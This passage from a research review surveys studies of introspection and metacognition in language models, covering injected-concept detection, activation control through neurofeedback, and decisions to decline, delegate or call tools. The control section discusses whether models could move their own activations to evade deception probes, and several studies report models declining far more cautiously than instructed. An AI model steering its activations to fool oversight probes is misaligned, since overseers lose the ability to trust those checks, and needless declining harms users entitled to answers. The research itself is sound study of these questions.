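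Lederman and Mahowald first argued that the difference between questions about the model itself and questions about another model showed direct access to its internal state. They withdrew that interpretation after further tests. The prompt about another model was longer, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, detection at the early layers fell for that prompt too. A short prompt about another model produced many more false reports than the long one, though often still fewer than the short prompt about the model itself. The remaining difference favours direct access, but they no longer treat it as strong evidence.

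### A signal missing from the output

A model that denies an injection may still carry a signal of it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model. As a model reads a conversation, it stores some of its internal results for each token and reuses them when it processes later tokens. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance, then removed the vector and asked about the injection. The model could answer correctly only by drawing on the stored results.

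With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how earlier internal states can reach later processing and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

They also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Under injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 for some prompts, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their two models. A low detection rate in the output can therefore understate what the activations contain.

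The effect of the prompt is hard to explain. The best of 24 combinations, with 84% accuracy where chance is 50%, asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler text. The document about introspection had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%. With the document, the model said "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did about equally well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained its weights, so the researchers infer that it cannot tell exactly what they did to it.

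Pearson-Vogel and colleagues disagree with Lederman and Mahowald about content. They showed the model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked which one they had injected. Because the answer was a digit and the injection had ended, a tendency to say the concept word would not help. They measured success by mutual information, the amount that the prediction reveals about which concept they had injected:

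*I* = *H*(predicted) − *H*(predicted | injected)

Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and a signal that only meant "something is unusual" would give 0. The result was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt, 1.05 with the document and 1.66 with the best combination.

But they took these readings at layer 62, before the final layers weakened the signal. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show that the effects of an injection persist, which does not mean that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. They call their result "concept-specific intervention reporting" and say that ordinary first-order processing could produce it.

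### The components behind a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced detection through the layers of Gemma 3 27B. They used a tool that breaks each layer's computation into features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of input, and found two groups of features that mattered for detection.

Gate features push the model towards answering "no". The most important ones are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. Evidence carriers are features in the layers soon after the injection. Hundreds of thousands of them each respond to disturbances in certain directions, and together they suppress the gates. When enough of them are active, the model no longer defaults to "no" and can report an injection.

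The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they returned the main gates to their undisturbed values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injection trials into undisturbed runs, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time, although none had taken place. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers wrote the start of the reply so that the model had to name a concept, it named the right one 57.7% of the time before the reset and 46.2% after. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection and naming are largely separate. Removing a small group of evidence carriers had little effect, so the evidence seems to be spread across many carriers.

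A vector and its opposite both triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs that the researchers built from easily detected concepts. This could not happen if a single direction controlled the answer, so it is evidence against the suggestion that injected vectors merely happen to point towards "yes".

The ability to detect injections appears during post-training. Without an injection, the base version of Gemma claimed to detect one 42% of the time, and injections did not make it more likely to claim this. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released a copy after each stage of training, so researchers could test when the ability appears. The model still gave many false alarms after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. It first distinguished injection trials from others after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour a preferred reply over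 a rejected one to the same prompt.

To find out why, the researchers started from the copy that had been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it in different ways on 5,000 preference pairs:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies reversed | −21.8 |

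Detection evidently depended on the contrast between good and bad replies rather than on their subject, since no single subject area was necessary and each was enough to produce some detection. The researchers do not know why the contrast has this effect.

Post-training may mainly teach models to answer "no" reliably by default, an answer that an injection can then override. The gates' characteristic response is much weaker in the base model, which often answers "yes" when nothing has been injected. Rubin and colleagues found that a base OLMo 3 model could usually identify which of nine sentences they had altered, so base models can report some information about their activations. They may lack only a reliable way to answer whether an injection occurred at all.

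Other parts of post-training seem to suppress detection. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials on which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. They also trained a single vector to improve reporting, which raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned a Qwen model to detect injections, and it reached a detection rate of 95.5%. However, training on the task can create a special-purpose detector, so this result does not show what the model could do before fine-tuning.

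### A concept pushed by the prompt alone

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so accuracy cannot show which one a model is reporting. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but placed a passage before the question that pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi".

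At first, the models could choose between only two answers, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished injection trials from undisturbed ones, much as Claude had, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on undisturbed trials, but it reported one on 11% of injection trials and 49% of gaslight trials.

A model with only two options has no good answer for a manipulated prompt, so the researchers then added a third option. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

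| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injected thought" | Model answers "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After an injection, the model usually answered that something had happened, but it was almost as likely to attribute this to the prompt as to an injection. It missed more than half of the manipulated prompts, even though the manipulation was plainly visible. When it reported interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. Its answers about the cause were therefore not entirely random, but the difference is too small to rely on, and with another wording the model performed near chance. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma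 also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect training could teach models to tell the two cases apart.

Singh and colleagues used the layer where each model did best, which was between layers 2 and 8, even in an 80-layer model. Lindsey got his best results in the middle of the network or later, as did Macar and colleagues. An injection so close to the input may resemble a change in the words, which would make the two harder to tell apart. But the search for the best layer included much later ones, and the models did no better there. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because people outside Anthropic cannot alter its activations. Lindsey did find that Claude Opus 4.1 could name an injected concept and also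 copy out the sentence it was reading at the time, so it did not simply mistake the injection for text. But he asked for the thought and the sentence separately, and the model never had to say where a concept had come from.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulated prompt also changes the model's activations. A model that mistakes such a prompt for an injection may have access to its state but be wrong about the cause. People make similar mistakes, as when someone notices a tune in her head but doesn't realize she heard it in a shop that morning. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its state without knowing where the state came from. The gaslight condition therefore counts against the claim that models detect interventions as such, but not against the claim that they have privileged access to their states, since nothing in the text reveals a real injection.

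Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also question whether a model that fails to report injections is unable to detect them. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' two-option test. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, it scored 55% with the plain prompt but between 79% and 94% when they added a document of any kind, including one about gardening. A null result with only one or two prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

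The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found addresses only some of the critics' objections. It rules out a general bias towards "yes" as the full explanation in Gemma. It also counts against the simplest version of Singh and colleagues' threshold rule, in which the model reports an injection whenever its activations grow too large, because the length of the injected vector did not explain which concepts the model detected. But, like the two-stage mechanism that Zou and colleagues found, this one might only relay a signal. Macar and colleagues compared injection trials with undisturbed ones, so their results do not show whether a prompt about an obsession with sushi would suppress the same gates. If it did, the gates would be responding to unusual states whatever their cause. If only injections suppressed them, the circuit would be tracking something more specific, though it could still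 be a relay.

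## When monitoring turns into control

A student who judges that she hasn't learned a page but never rereads it has monitored her learning without controlling it. Researchers disagree about whether the equivalent in a language model is metacognition. Liu and colleagues describe metacognition as a loop in which monitoring guides control, but several of the definitions they collected require only that a model assess what it knows. Cacioli, following Nelson and Narens, points out that a system can also exercise control without monitoring, by applying the same policy to its right and wrong answers.

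Researchers also use "control" for two different abilities. One is changing activations on request. The other is changing what happens next, for example by declining a question, delegating it, checking an answer, stopping or spending more effort. Nelson and Narens meant the second, as when their student spends more time on a page. Control over activations matters for safety because developers use probes on activations to detect deception, and a model that could alter its activations might evade them.

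### Imitating a label

Li and colleagues tested control of activations with the same kind of labelled sentences they had used to test reporting. After up to 256 examples, they told the model to imitate label 0 or label 1. In the explicit version of the task, the model wrote its own sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers supplied a sentence at random, so the model could not choose the words. They then measured how far the activations lay along the target direction:

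*d* = (mean score when imitating 1 − mean score when imitating 0) / standard deviation

A positive *d* means that the activations moved as instructed. They did in both versions, but much more when the model wrote the sentence. The effect was largest for the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and it was generally larger in bigger models and deeper layers. It was also imprecise, because prompts aimed at one direction moved others too. The principal components with the most variation usually moved more in response to prompts aimed at other directions than to prompts aimed at them.

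Aoki and colleagues object that the explicit version requires no special access to activations. If the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, a model can simply write another sentence about a kind act, and words like "help" will produce the matching activations. They extend the objection to the implicit version, in which the model may still plan a sentence that fits the label. Traces of that plan could show up in its activations while it processes the researchers' sentence.

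### The same sentence fifty times

To rule out these explanations, Aoki and colleagues removed the labelled examples. They told the model to maximise a score, without explaining what the score measured, and to reply with the same sentence on all 50 turns. After each reply, they applied a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth to the model's activations and showed the model a score from 0 to 100. The score rose with the probe's output in one condition, fell as the output rose in another, and was random in a third. A model that could control the relevant activations would raise the probe's output in the first condition and lower it in the second.

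At the middle layer, the output of the sentiment probe rose in all three conditions, so much of the change was unrelated to the feedback. The researchers then compared the first two conditions at the final turn, using both the probe's output and the model's own judgment of the sentence. Across four models, three datasets and five layers, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction. The effects were all small, and the number of significant results varied between models, with 19 of 30 for Qwen3-8B but only 6 of 30 for Qwen3-32B.

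Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control. But 45 results were significant after correction for the number of tests, which is too many to attribute to chance, so the feedback had some effect, although that effect may not have been control. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment dataset. A run of high scores is good news, and reading it could make a model's activations more positive without the model controlling them. Aoki and colleagues also note that, although success on this test would be evidence of the ability, failure does not show that a model lacks it.

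### Scores that another model can move

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested the objection that a model can move its scores just by writing suitable text. They separated the model that writes the sentences from the model whose activations are scored. A model that uses access to its own activations to choose sentences should move its own scores more than an equally skilled outside writer can.

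In their first experiment, each of five models wrote sentences for itself and for the other four, and saw the resulting score after each of 20 turns. The researchers used 42 scores, most of which they designed to be hard to guess from the text, such as how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. A hundred points covered nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences. To remove changes unrelated to the feedback, they subtracted the results of matching sessions with random scores. They then fitted a simple formula to the pairs in which the writer and the scored model were different:

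shift ≈ *m* + *a*(writer) + *b*(scored model)

Here *m* is the average shift, *a* is the writer's skill at the task, and *b* is how easily the scored model's activations move.

Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, while the other three models moved theirs by at most one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model moved its own scores significantly more than the formula predicted. The two models had learned from the conversation which sentences moved the scores.

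A model might also change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. The second experiment tested this separately by using the same fixed sentence as the reply on all 30 turns and asking ten models to raise or lower the score. By the end, the gap between the two instructions was 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B, and no more than 0.2 in either direction for each of the other seven models. Each gap combines the shifts under both instructions, so even the largest is an average shift of only 0.9 points in the requested direction, compared with 24 for Gemma when it could write freely.

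This is the best evidence so far that feedback alone can lead a model to change its activations, because the text was identical and the scores mostly had no obvious meaning. But the effect is tiny, and nobody knows how the displayed numbers produce it. Baldelli and colleagues do not claim that it involves introspection. When they ran similar tests with probes for deception and other safety-related concepts, no model learned to lower those scores.

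Telling a model how the researchers computed the score rarely helped when the sentence was fixed. A direct instruction to think about something can have a clearer effect. Baldelli and colleagues cite a study by Kowalski and colleagues in which models were told to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept became easier to detect in the activations of almost every model. When told not to think about the concept, models reduced its detectability only to the level expected without any mention of it. Aoki and colleagues point out that these tests do not require privileged access, since the instruction reveals the target.

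A definition of metacognition should not require this kind of control. With neurofeedback, people can learn to control even a single neuron, but a student does not need that skill to regulate her studying.

### Answer or delegate

Behavioural tests measure something closer to what psychologists mean by control. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted two such tests from research on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult trial. Ackerman wanted to avoid self-reports because models learn from human writing how to sound introspective.

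In the Delegate Game, a model first sees a series of questions and whether a simulated teammate answered each one correctly. For each new question, it must then either answer or pass the question to the teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many right as possible between them, so the model should keep a question only when it is more likely than the teammate to get it right.

Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, which gave two measures of how hard each question was for that model. One was whether it had answered correctly. The other, available for some models, was the entropy of the probabilities it gave to the answer options:

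*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one option and highest when it is spread evenly. Ackerman then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the decision to delegate, after removing the influence of visible features such as the question's topic and length. For some models, Ackerman also removed the influence of the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

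Many of the 17 models were more likely to delegate questions that were hard for them in particular, and newer models tended to do this better. The correlations with delegation were modest, reaching at most 0.3 for correctness and nearly 0.5 for entropy. Visible features of the questions often predicted delegation at least as well. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For instance, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

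Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team score higher than the better of the two members would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. A model can do poorly in this game even if it monitors its own uncertainty well. OpenAI's models tended to keep questions they should have delegated, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Such models might have a good signal of their uncertainty but also a strong tendency to answer.

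### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question from the earlier test, told it, sometimes falsely, that its previous answer was wrong, and asked it to choose a different one. The model could not see its previous answer, so it had to work out what it would have said and then avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the message said that the previous response had been lost. The score is the increase in changed answers as a share of the largest possible increase:

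lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

Ackerman checked whether a model could do this without anticipating its answer. A model that picked at random would do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong. One that picked implausible options would not favour its original second choice, and one that added noise to its decisions would raise their entropy. Of the 12 models with enough data for these checks, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that none of these strategies explained on either set of multiple-choice questions.

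Models changed their answers more often when they had been less certain to begin with. This is hard to reconcile with self-prediction, because a model that predicts its own answer should most easily avoid the answers it is confident in. A simpler explanation could be that telling the model its previous answer was wrong lowers the probability of the leading option, so that a close second overtakes it. This mechanism depends on the model's own preferences, but it need not represent what the model would say.

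### Whether confidence causes a model to decline

A correlation between low confidence and declining to answer does not show that one causes the other, since hard questions could produce both. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for a causal link in four phases. They first measured each model's confidence on 1,000 four-option factual questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the model decline.

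GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which ones it declined than the questions' general difficulty, their wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%.

In the third phase, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its best answer to declining, and over 25 on which that preference was weak. They used the difference between the two averages as a vector for high confidence. Gemma declined 28% of questions when they left its activations unchanged, 7% when they added the vector at its greatest strength, and 67% when they subtracted it. According to their statistical analysis, a shift in probability from declining to answering accounted for about two-thirds of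 the effect.

This is strong evidence that the vector affects declining, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers chose the questions partly by how much probability the model gave to declining, so the vector may push directly for or against the fifth option. The statistical analysis can't rule this out, because Gemma always gave its most probable response, so a shift in probability from declining to answering is almost the same as declining less.

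Kumaran later ran a cleaner test in Gemma 4, using a vector for stated confidence taken from activations recorded before the prompt mentioned declining. Adding that vector also changed how often the model declined. In both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, activations recorded just after the answer predicted whether the model would decline, and did so better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

The signal behind these decisions is therefore not mainly a signal of error. Kumaran measured the difference with a gap between two AUROCs:

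gap = AUROC for predicting the decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

For confidence on a verbal scale, the gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26. For token probabilities, it was near zero or negative in seven of the eight. A positive gap could arise simply because the model compares its confidence with a threshold. But the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain still predicted the decision, although it barely predicted correctness. A model's behaviour can thus depend on an internal signal even when much of that signal has little to do with whether the model is right.

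In the last phase of the earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from declining to answering when its confidence equalled the threshold. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to do either was

*T* = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence, *T* is about 46%, so GPT-4o declined half the time even when the instruction allowed answers at 46% confidence. It adjusted its behaviour to the instruction but was far too cautious. Gemma 3 barely responded to the original wording. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them it declined more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

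### Uncertainty that goes unused

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less control when they varied the cost of a mistake. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining scored zero. A model with confidence *c* therefore expects *c* − (1 − *c*)λ points from answering, and it should answer only if

*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

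With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, the model needs at least 91% confidence to justify answering, and with a penalty of 100 it needs 99%. But the models answered almost everything at every penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. On that set, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when penalties were 10 or more, yet its choices matched the rule on only 26% of the questions. Explicitly telling it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

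When software applied the rule to the models' stated confidence, their scores improved. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the stated confidence was useful but that the models didn't use it. However, a model that declined every question would have scored zero, higher than any of the ten models scored on this test even with the rule. The gains show that the models answered too often, but they may be little evidence of whether confidence was lower on wrong answers.

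GPT-4o readily declined to answer in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, but their prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and recommended the fifth option, declining, when in doubt. The two studies used different models and questions, so any comparison is tentative. Perhaps models act on their uncertainty when a prompt encourages them to decline, but fail to work out for themselves how cautious to be when there is a penalty.

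### A calculator the model does not use

Decisions about tools offer another test, because researchers can check whether a model needed the tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four models the same question ten times without tools. If a model failed at least once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems:

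| | Needed and used | Needed but not used | Used but not needed | Neither needed nor used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% |

Llama 3.2 3B did not use the calculator for three-quarters of the problems where it needed it. Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake and used the calculator when it didn't need to, which does little harm when the tool is a calculator.

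For most of the models, a probe could predict fairly well from the activations whether the calculator was necessary. Another probe predicted whether the model would use it. In the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model computes its next token, the directions the two probes had learned were almost perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe a gap between knowing and doing. When they used the first probe to force or block calls on new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B. Here the probe and the software control the tool, as in build B of the hospital assistant.

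*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports similar results for six models, whose activations predicted whether a tool was necessary with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. Extra reasoning did not reliably help the models act on this information. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to reason before acting reduced its tool-calling performance from 79.5% to 31.2%.

But a probe may predict a model's failures even if the model has no representation of its own chance of failing. A long multiplication is harder than a short sum, and any model that reads the problem will represent features such as its length. The probe learns from the researchers' labels which of these features go with that model's failures, so the model need not have linked them itself. Cheng and colleagues note that arithmetic problems have surface features that indicate their difficulty, and their probes did less well on factual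 questions, where the wording offers fewer clues.

The method also makes most errors likely to look like failures to act on what the model knows. The researchers trained the probe to predict when the tool was necessary, so it is often right. Whenever the model's behaviour differs from a correct prediction, they count the error as a failure to act. To show that the model itself had the information, they would need evidence that the information affected something else the model did, such as its stated confidence.

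### Declining by habit

The opposite case is a model that declines to answer without any sign that it is likely to be wrong. DeepSeek R1 came close to this in Cacioli's tests. It withdrew most of its answers, right or wrong, so its withdrawals changed the outcome but were hardly selective.

A habit can also be limited to a topic. Suppose developers find that a model often gives wrong drug doses and train it to decline every question about them. The model then declines more often when it would have been wrong, but the developers did the monitoring and the model detects only the topic. Researchers could expose the habit by testing whether the model declines more often on the dose questions it would get wrong than on those it would get right, or whether changing its internal confidence without changing the question affects how often it declines.

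Habit and monitoring can also operate together. GPT-4o declined 57% of its questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69%. Declining at random would have left accuracy at about 64%, so the model was selective, but only slightly. By a rough calculation from these figures, it had previously answered about 60% of the declined questions correctly.

### The thermostat

A thermostat monitors the temperature and controls it by switching the heating on or off. A definition of metacognition that required only this kind of feedback loop would include thermostats.

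Requiring a system to monitor itself excludes a thermostat, which monitors a room. It doesn't exclude a computer processor that slows down when it overheats, because the processor measures its own state and changes its own operation. But the processor's temperature doesn't indicate whether its calculations are right. A definition can exclude the processor by requiring that the monitored information be about how the task is going, such as whether an answer is likely to be wrong.

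Error-correcting memory is harder to exclude. It stores extra digits with its data and uses them to detect and repair corruption, so it monitors whether its own processing has gone wrong and acts on the result. Nelson and Narens's requirement that the meta level contain a model of the object level might exclude it, but only if "model" means more than a reliable signal. Singh and colleagues' example of the bimetallic strip raises the same difficulty.

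It is simpler to accept error-correcting memory as a minimal case and describe how much further a language model goes. The memory checks for one kind of fault and has one response. A more capable system would use a single estimate of its reliability to decide whether to search, ask for help or think longer, and would be more cautious when an error would be more serious. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many models still could not adjust their caution in this way.

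### Whether a definition should require control

A definition that strictly requires control would exclude clear cases of monitoring. A student in an exam may know that her answer is probably wrong but have no time to fix it. Similarly, a model that must choose one of four options can have accurate confidence in its answer even though it cannot decline to answer. Whether a system acts on its monitoring also depends on what its prompt, training and tools allow, so under this definition a model could gain or lose metacognition when someone added or removed an option to decline.

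However, monitoring must have some effect. Information that only an outside probe can use has not reached any meta level in the model. A written confidence rating that depends on the information is enough to show that the information has reached one, even if the rating does not affect what the model does next. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' models may have monitored their uncertainty without using it, provided their ratings were informative about errors. Cheng and colleagues' results do not establish monitoring, because they show only the probe using the information.

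Claiming that a model regulates itself requires more evidence than claiming that it monitors itself. A researcher has to name the action, show that it happens more often when the model is likely to be wrong, and show that changing the internal signal changes the action. If a hospital only shows the assistant's confidence to a nurse, good monitoring is enough, because the nurse decides what to do. If the assistant decides for itself when to look up a dose, the hospital needs evidence about those decisions.

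## Monitors and controllers built around the model

A language model may contain signs that it is about to fail without acting on them. Engineers can then have another component decide what to do, as Cheng and colleagues did when they used a probe and software to control a model's calculator calls. Researchers also call this metacognition, although the larger system containing the model, rather than the model itself, does the self-monitoring.

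The approach is older than language models. Since about 1980, AI researchers have worked on metareasoning, in which one process in a program determines how much another process should compute.

### How long to compute before acting

Suppose a delivery company's planning program has found a route that takes 60 minutes. It can send the driver off now or spend another minute looking for a shorter route. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program should carry out a computation only if the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their measure, the value of computation:

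VOC(*c*, *b*) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

Here *c* is the computation and *b* is the program's current belief state. Both terms assume that the program also chooses its later computations well. If another minute of search has a 30% chance of finding a route that is 10 minutes shorter, the expected saving is 3 minutes for 1 minute of searching, so the program should keep searching. If the chance then drops to 5%, the expected saving is only half a minute, so the driver should leave.

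This arithmetic covers only the next computation. An exact calculation would have to cover every later sequence of computations, which could take more time than it saves. According to an outline of their book on the website CogSci Summaries, Russell and Wefald simplified in the same way, treating each computation as if the program would act immediately afterwards. This shortcut can make a program stop computing too early when two computations help only if done together.

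In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja (2011) describe such programs as having three levels. In a route planner, driving the route is the ground level, searching for a route is the object level, and deciding when to stop searching is the meta level. They note that researchers had studied control more than monitoring. The planner shows why this was possible, because its stopping rule needs only an estimate of how much another minute of searching would improve the route.

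Other programs monitored themselves in more detail. Meta-AQUA, which Cox built with Ram, explained odd events in stories and recorded each decision it made. When an explanation failed, the program used the record to work out why its reasoning had gone wrong, then set learning goals. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) treats explicit records of this sort as the key characteristic of the field. The planner keeps no such record, so the older literature already used the same terms for programs that monitored themselves to very different degrees.

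The cost rule has since carried over to language models. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model during training as follows:

reward = log P(right answer | question, reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × number of reasoning tokens

The first two terms measure how much the written reasoning helps, and γ sets the penalty for each token. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. However, the training program weighed the benefit of reasoning against its length, and the finished model has only the resulting learned behavior.

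*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same thinking to agents that operate software through its screens. But it notes that such an agent may have to act to check something, so monitoring is not always purely internal.

### A probe that overrules the model

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, built MeCo, which decides whether a model should call a tool or search for documents:

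1. The model reads a question and writes "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether it needs a tool, followed by a short explanation.
2. A probe scores the model's activations at that first word, in one of the last few layers.
3. Software compares the score with a threshold, using a different one for "Yes" and "No", and makes the final decision.

On the Metatool test, Llama 3 8B's first word was right 58.3% of the time when the prompt contained only the question and an instruction. MeCo was right 74.0% of the time. A simpler method, which ignores the activations and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" using the best cut-off, was right 62.7% of the time. The probe therefore seems to use information that the output probabilities lack.

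The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. When the prompt included reasons for using tools and five examples, MeCo scored 65.0% and the simpler method 63.5%. Fine-tuning the model on 4,000 examples raised its own accuracy to 80.8%, and MeCo added only 1.5 points. In a test of when to search for documents, Llama scored 63% alone, 75% with the better cut-off and 76% with MeCo, so nearly all of the gain came from changing the cut-off.

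It is also unclear what the probe detects. Li and colleagues recorded the model's activations under paired prompts that asked for strong or weak metacognition, then built the probe from the main direction in which the two sets differed. The probe distinguished those prompted conditions almost perfectly, but that is a different task from predicting whether a model needs help. In the document test, the questions that required a search were about recent news and the others were about common facts, so recognising the topic would have been enough to tell them apart. Li and colleagues scored only the decision, not whether users got better answers.

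### One model in three roles

Oh and Gobet proposed Monitor-Generate-Verify, an algorithmic version of Flavell's account, but did not test it. Oh (2025) turned it into a working system in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*. Llama 3.1 8B performs every role in the system, and software passes text from one role to the next.

The model first rates a problem's difficulty from 0 to 1 without solving it. It then picks one of 20 strategies and writes a solution within a limit of 400 + 400 × difficulty tokens. Finally, it scores the solution from 0 to 1 for coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question. If the average is at least 0.85, the software stops. Otherwise, the scores feed into a new difficulty rating and the model tries again. If no solution reaches 0.85 in three attempts, the software returns the one with the highest average.

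This system solved 75.4% of 659 school mathematics problems. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own solution, solved 68.4%. Self-Verification, in which a model generates several solutions and checks them by working backwards, solved 67.1%.

The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment doesn't show that monitoring caused it. The system took 9.6 seconds per problem, compared with 7.0 and 7.5 for the other two. Unlike the rival methods, it also had a list of strategies that other researchers had compiled by having GPT-4, a stronger model, label problems from the same collection. Oh also didn't measure whether the difficulty ratings predicted which problems the model would get wrong.

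### A small model that supervises a large one

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts Nelson and Narens's two levels in separate models. A reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters solves mathematics problems, and a general-purpose model with 1.5 or 3 billion supervises it.

Before work starts, the supervisor lists the problem's given information, goal and constraints. It then rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, which determines how the larger model should reason and for how long.

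While the larger model writes, software counts certain words in each stretch of text. "Let" and "assume" tend to mark steps in a derivation, while "wait" and "alternatively" tend to mark changes of approach. For a set of words T and a stretch of text C,

frequency = number of words from T in C / length of C

If either frequency passes its threshold, or too much time has passed without a check, the supervisor examines that stretch. It looks for errors such as wrong arithmetic or a misapplied theorem, and for failures of method such as repeating the same reasoning. When it finds one, it writes advice, and the software forces the larger model to produce that advice word for word by setting the probability of each token to 1. When the budget runs out, the software inserts a statement in the same way that the model has finished thinking, and the model has to answer.

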